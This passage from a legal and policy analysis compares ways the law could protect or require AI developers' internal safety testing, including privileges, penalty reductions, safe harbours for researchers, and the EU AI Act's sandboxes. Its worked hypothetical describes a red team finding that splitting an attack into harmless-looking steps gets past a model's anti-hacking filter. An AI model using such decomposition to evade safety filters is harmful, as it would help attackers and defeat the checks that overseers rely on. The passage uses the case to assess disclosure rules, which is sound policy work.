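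Privileges can cover tests that have not yet been invented more easily than requirements can. The CFPB expressly allows lenders to develop new methods, and the results qualify for protection if the test meets the usual conditions. But the lending rule, the Texas audit act and the EPA's policy all deny protection to tests or data that the law requires. If lawmakers combined one of these protections with a duty as vague as "state of the art", a developer could not be sure that its new test was voluntary and might therefore skip it. A list of required tests would solve this if the regulator updated it often and treated all other tests as voluntary.

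Laws that protect self-testing don't have to exclude compulsory tests. In *Dowling*, the Ninth Circuit suggested that it might be unfair to make a company give an opponent a damaging assessment that the government had forced it to write. A regulator that needs candid results could therefore require a test and still restrict how private opponents use the results.

### One safeguard failure under each rule

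Suppose a developer tells customers that a filter stops its model from helping hackers. After the model goes on sale, the company's red team finds that splitting an attack into steps that each look harmless gets past the filter in 12 of 400 attempts. The repair takes 40 days. Suppose also that the claim is unlawful and that lawmakers have adapted the existing rules to cover it.

| Rule | What stays hidden | What the law forgives | What the regulator learns | If the developer leaves the fault |
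|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending-style privilege | Results, transcripts and staff opinions | Nothing, but the regulator needs other evidence | That a test took place, when and how | It loses the privilege |
| EPA-style penalty reduction | Most of the audit report | The punitive part of the fine | The fault within 21 days, then the repair | It can face the full penalty |
| Texas red-teaming defence | Everything, unless someone complains | Liability under that law | Metrics and known limitations, if it asks | The defence may still apply |
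| Aviation-style use restriction | Names and identifying details | Penalties based on the report | The fault and how it arises | Protection may not cover a deliberate choice |
| EU-style duty to test | Nothing from the Commission | Nothing | The test documents, if it asks | The Commission can fine it |

Under a lending-style privilege, the developer would repair this fault, but only in its own filter. Other developers' filters may have the same weakness, and neither they nor the regulator would hear about it. With an EPA-style rule or a confidential reporting system, the regulator could warn them within weeks. The EPA-style rule also encourages a quick repair, and this developer would meet the 60-day deadline.

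Only the duty to test penalises a developer for not testing at all. It doesn't reward testing beyond what the law requires, so a developer that fears the result might make 20 attempts instead of 400 and have about a 54% chance of missing this fault. For a test like this, a regulator would do best to require a minimum number of attempts and reduce the penalty for any fault that the developer reports and repairs.

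### Safe harbours for AI

In AI policy, a "safe harbour" often means protection for outside researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes an open letter of March 2024 in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for such protection. Developers' terms of service can discourage good-faith testing, since a tester who breaks them risks a ban or a lawsuit. HackerOne, which connects businesses with security researchers, has published a framework for authorising such tests, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*.

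These proposals protect researchers from developers and don't restrict what regulators can demand. Developers would gain less by staying silent about a fault they had found, because an outsider might find it too and publish it. The proposals don't help with models that developers keep in-house.

Other proposals protect developers, as the EU AI Act already does in regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under a national authority's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act, although it must still compensate anyone it harms. This arrangement is better for the public than a privilege because the authority sees problems as they arise.

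US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in 2025. It would shield developers from some lawsuits over mistakes their products make when professionals such as doctors use them. In return, developers would have to publish documents describing how the model works and where it fails. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have let private organisations certify developers as safe and given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits, but it stalled.

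The main objection to protecting developers is that they could use the protection to conceal known dangers. The EPA has raised this objection to audit privileges, and the Ninth Circuit has raised it to privileged safety reviews. The objection is stronger for AI because, as Stanford HAI points out, governments and independent researchers already have no way to validate the results of developers' internal red-teaming. A certificate or privilege could make this worse if it let a developer claim to test thoroughly while withholding the results.

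Lawmakers can answer much of this objection by ending the protection when a developer knows about a fault and doesn't repair it, as the lending privilege does. But they would have to decide what counts as a repair. If the developer in the example reduces the failures from 12 in 400 attempts to 3, it has made the model safer but left a known weakness in place. Under the lending rule, a judge can read the results in private to decide whether a bank has done enough. A judge in an AI case would probably need an independent engineer to run the test again.
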